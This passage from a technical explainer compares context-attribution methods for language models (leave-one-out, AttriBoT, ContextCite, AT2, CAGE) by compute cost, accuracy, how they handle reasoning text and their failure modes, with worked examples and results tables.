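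Suppose a prompt has 100 sentences of equal length, split evenly into ten paragraphs, and one run of the 70-billion-parameter model on the full prompt is one unit of compute. Leave-one-out takes 100 runs on 99 sentences each, or 99 units (the full prompt needs no extra run because the model already processed it when generating the answer). Searching by paragraph first takes ten runs on 90 sentences each, or 9 units. If we keep two paragraphs, searching their sentences takes another 20 runs on 19 sentences each, or 3.8 units, for a total of 12.8.

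| Method | Cost in full-length runs |
| --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 99 |
| With cached computation | 49.5 |
| Paragraphs first, keeping two of ten | 12.8 |
| 8-billion-parameter stand-in | 11.3 |
| The stand-in chooses ten sentences, the large model rescores them | 12.2 |
| Paragraphs first, with a 1-billion-parameter stand-in | 0.2 |
| ContextCite with 32 prompts | 16 |

ContextCite uses 16 units of compute because its prompts contain half the sentences on average. In practice, the fastest combinations in AttriBoT were over 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out and took about a thirtieth as long as generating the answer.

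Liu and colleagues judged a method's accuracy by whether it ranked the same sentences highest as exact leave-one-out did. By this standard, AttriBoT could match ContextCite with far less computation. But ContextCite estimates a sentence's effect when about half of the prompt is missing, so a disagreement with leave-one-out isn't necessarily an error. On a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, average attention did unusually well and was competitive with AttriBoT. Attention's reliability seems to vary between large models as well as small ones.

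AttriBoT has the same problem with repeated facts as leave-one-out, and the paper recommends removing duplicate text first. If the two copies of the bridge sentence are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs score 0 and the coarse-to-fine search may discard them.

A stand-in needs only the text of the large model's answer, so a user could apply one to a commercial model that returns nothing else. However, the scores describe the stand-in's behaviour rather than the large model's. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the stand-in came from a different model family, and most commercial models have no small public relative to use as a stand-in.

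### When the prompt acts through reasoning text

Like gradients, these methods can all miss a sentence that affects the answer indirectly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that reads a document mentioning a man's birth year and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The methods give the document little credit for the age, because the model can calculate it from the first sentence it wrote. The problem is worse for reasoning models because they may write thousands of tokens before the final answer.

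For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, AT2 scored sentences in the model's reasoning as well as in any supplied document. It again beat average attention and gradient norms. The scores identify the reasoning steps that led directly to the answer, but not the parts of the prompt that led to those steps.

CAGE, the path-tracing method from *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, covers those parts too. It can use any existing attribution method as its base:

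1. Score every earlier sentence, from the prompt or the model's output, for its effect on each generated sentence.
2. Set negative scores to 0 and divide the rest by their total, so that the scores for each generated sentence add up to 1.
3. Multiply the scores along each path from the answer back to the prompt, and add up the paths.

Suppose a reasoning step depends 0.8 on prompt sentence P and 0.2 on prompt sentence Q. The answer depends 0.1 on P, 0.3 on Q and 0.6 on the reasoning step. Q has the higher direct score, but including the indirect path through the reasoning step gives P a total of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and Q a total of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42. If A is the matrix of all the normalised scores and I is the identity matrix, A(I − A)⁻¹ gives the total for every pair of sentences at once.

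The paper tested CAGE on five base methods, four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and three tasks. The tasks were arithmetic problems, questions that combine several facts (MoreHopQA), and instructions to list some of the facts in the prompt. The table shows the arithmetic results for Llama 3 8B. The deletion score is the area under the deletion curve, and lower is better. Coverage is the fraction of relevant prompt sentences that got a reasonable share of the credit, and higher is better.

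| Base method | Deletion, direct | Deletion, CAGE | Coverage, direct | Coverage, CAGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.429 | 0.412 | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.429 | 0.409 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| Removal, KL divergence | 0.238 | 0.222 | 0.441 | 0.502 |
| ReAGent | 0.277 | 0.218 | 0.309 | 0.472 |
| Removal, log-probability | 0.285 | 0.221 | 0.262 | 0.437 |

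(The paper calls the KL method context length probing, but it replaces sentences one at a time instead of lengthening the context.)

CAGE improved the deletion scores in all 120 comparisons across the three tasks, although some of the gains were very small. The average improvement was 16% on arithmetic and 11% on the other two tasks. On this Llama model, the choice of base method mattered more than the tracing. Integrated gradients with CAGE did much worse than any of the removal methods without CAGE. The tests didn't include ContextCite or AT2 as base methods.

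The coverage results are weaker evidence. A relevant sentence counts as covered if it gets between 0.5 and 1.5 times the credit it would get if the relevant sentences split the credit equally. The arithmetic prompts contain distractors that read "Unrelated sentence." In the paper's main example, relevant sentences and distractors alternate, so giving every sentence the same score would give perfect coverage. Tracing influence through many steps tends to spread credit out, which may explain part of the improvement.

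Normalising the scores also has drawbacks. Because the scores for each generated sentence must add up to 1, CAGE always assigns the whole answer to the prompt, even if the model relied entirely on what it learned in training. CAGE also doesn't allow negative scores, so it can't represent a sentence that made the answer less likely. The paper found that without these two restrictions, values could grow uncontrollably as they passed through the graph. With log-probability removal on Qwen 3 8B, the deletion score for MoreHopQA was 0.186 with both restrictions and 0.214 with neither, compared with about 0.24 for direct scores.

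### Costs side by side

The last table compares the main methods on a prompt of 100 sentences. The memory figures assume an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 layers, 30 tokens per sentence, an answer of 50 tokens and two bytes per number. Storing one vector per token at every layer takes 0.8 gigabytes, and a backward pass usually stores several per token and layer. Attention methods need only the weights from the answer's tokens to the prompt's tokens, which take about 0.3 gigabytes. Storing every attention matrix in full would take 18 gigabytes.

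The table's CAGE figure is based on 20 sentences of reasoning before the answer, with leave-one-out as the base method. Leave-one-out deletes one sentence per run and rescores everything after it, which takes 121 runs in total, including the original. With a gradient method as the base, CAGE needs at least one backward pass per generated sentence.

| Method | Access | Passes for 100 sentences | Extra memory | Sign of scores | Chief failure |
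| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | probability | 101 forward | none | both | gives repeated facts 0 |
| Shapley, 100 orders | probability | about 9,900 forward | none | both | hides whether sentences are interchangeable |
| ContextCite | probability | 32 to 256 forward | none | both | scores shrink with each copy of a fact |
| ProxySPEX | probability | about 1,300 to 5,300 forward | none | both | learns from prompts with half the text missing |
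| Context length probing | probability | 101 forward | none | both | credit depends on the order of the text |
| C-LIME | text-only | about 1,000 new answers | none | both | similarity measures can miss a changed fact |
| Gradient norm | white-box | 1 forward, 1 backward | several times 0.8 GB | positive only | near 0 when the output is saturated |
| Integrated gradients | white-box | 20 to 300 of each | several times 0.8 GB | both | erratic from model to model |
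| AttnLRP | white-box | 1 or 2 forward, 1 backward | several times 0.8 GB, less with recomputation | both | needs special rules for each model design |
| Average attention | white-box | none beyond the original run | 0.3 GB | positive only | counts heads that don't affect the answer |
| AT2 | white-box | none beyond the original run, after about 64,000 in training | 0.3 GB | both | misses interactions |
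| CAGE | same as its base method | 121 forward with leave-one-out | same as its base method | positive only | credits the prompt for what the model already knew |
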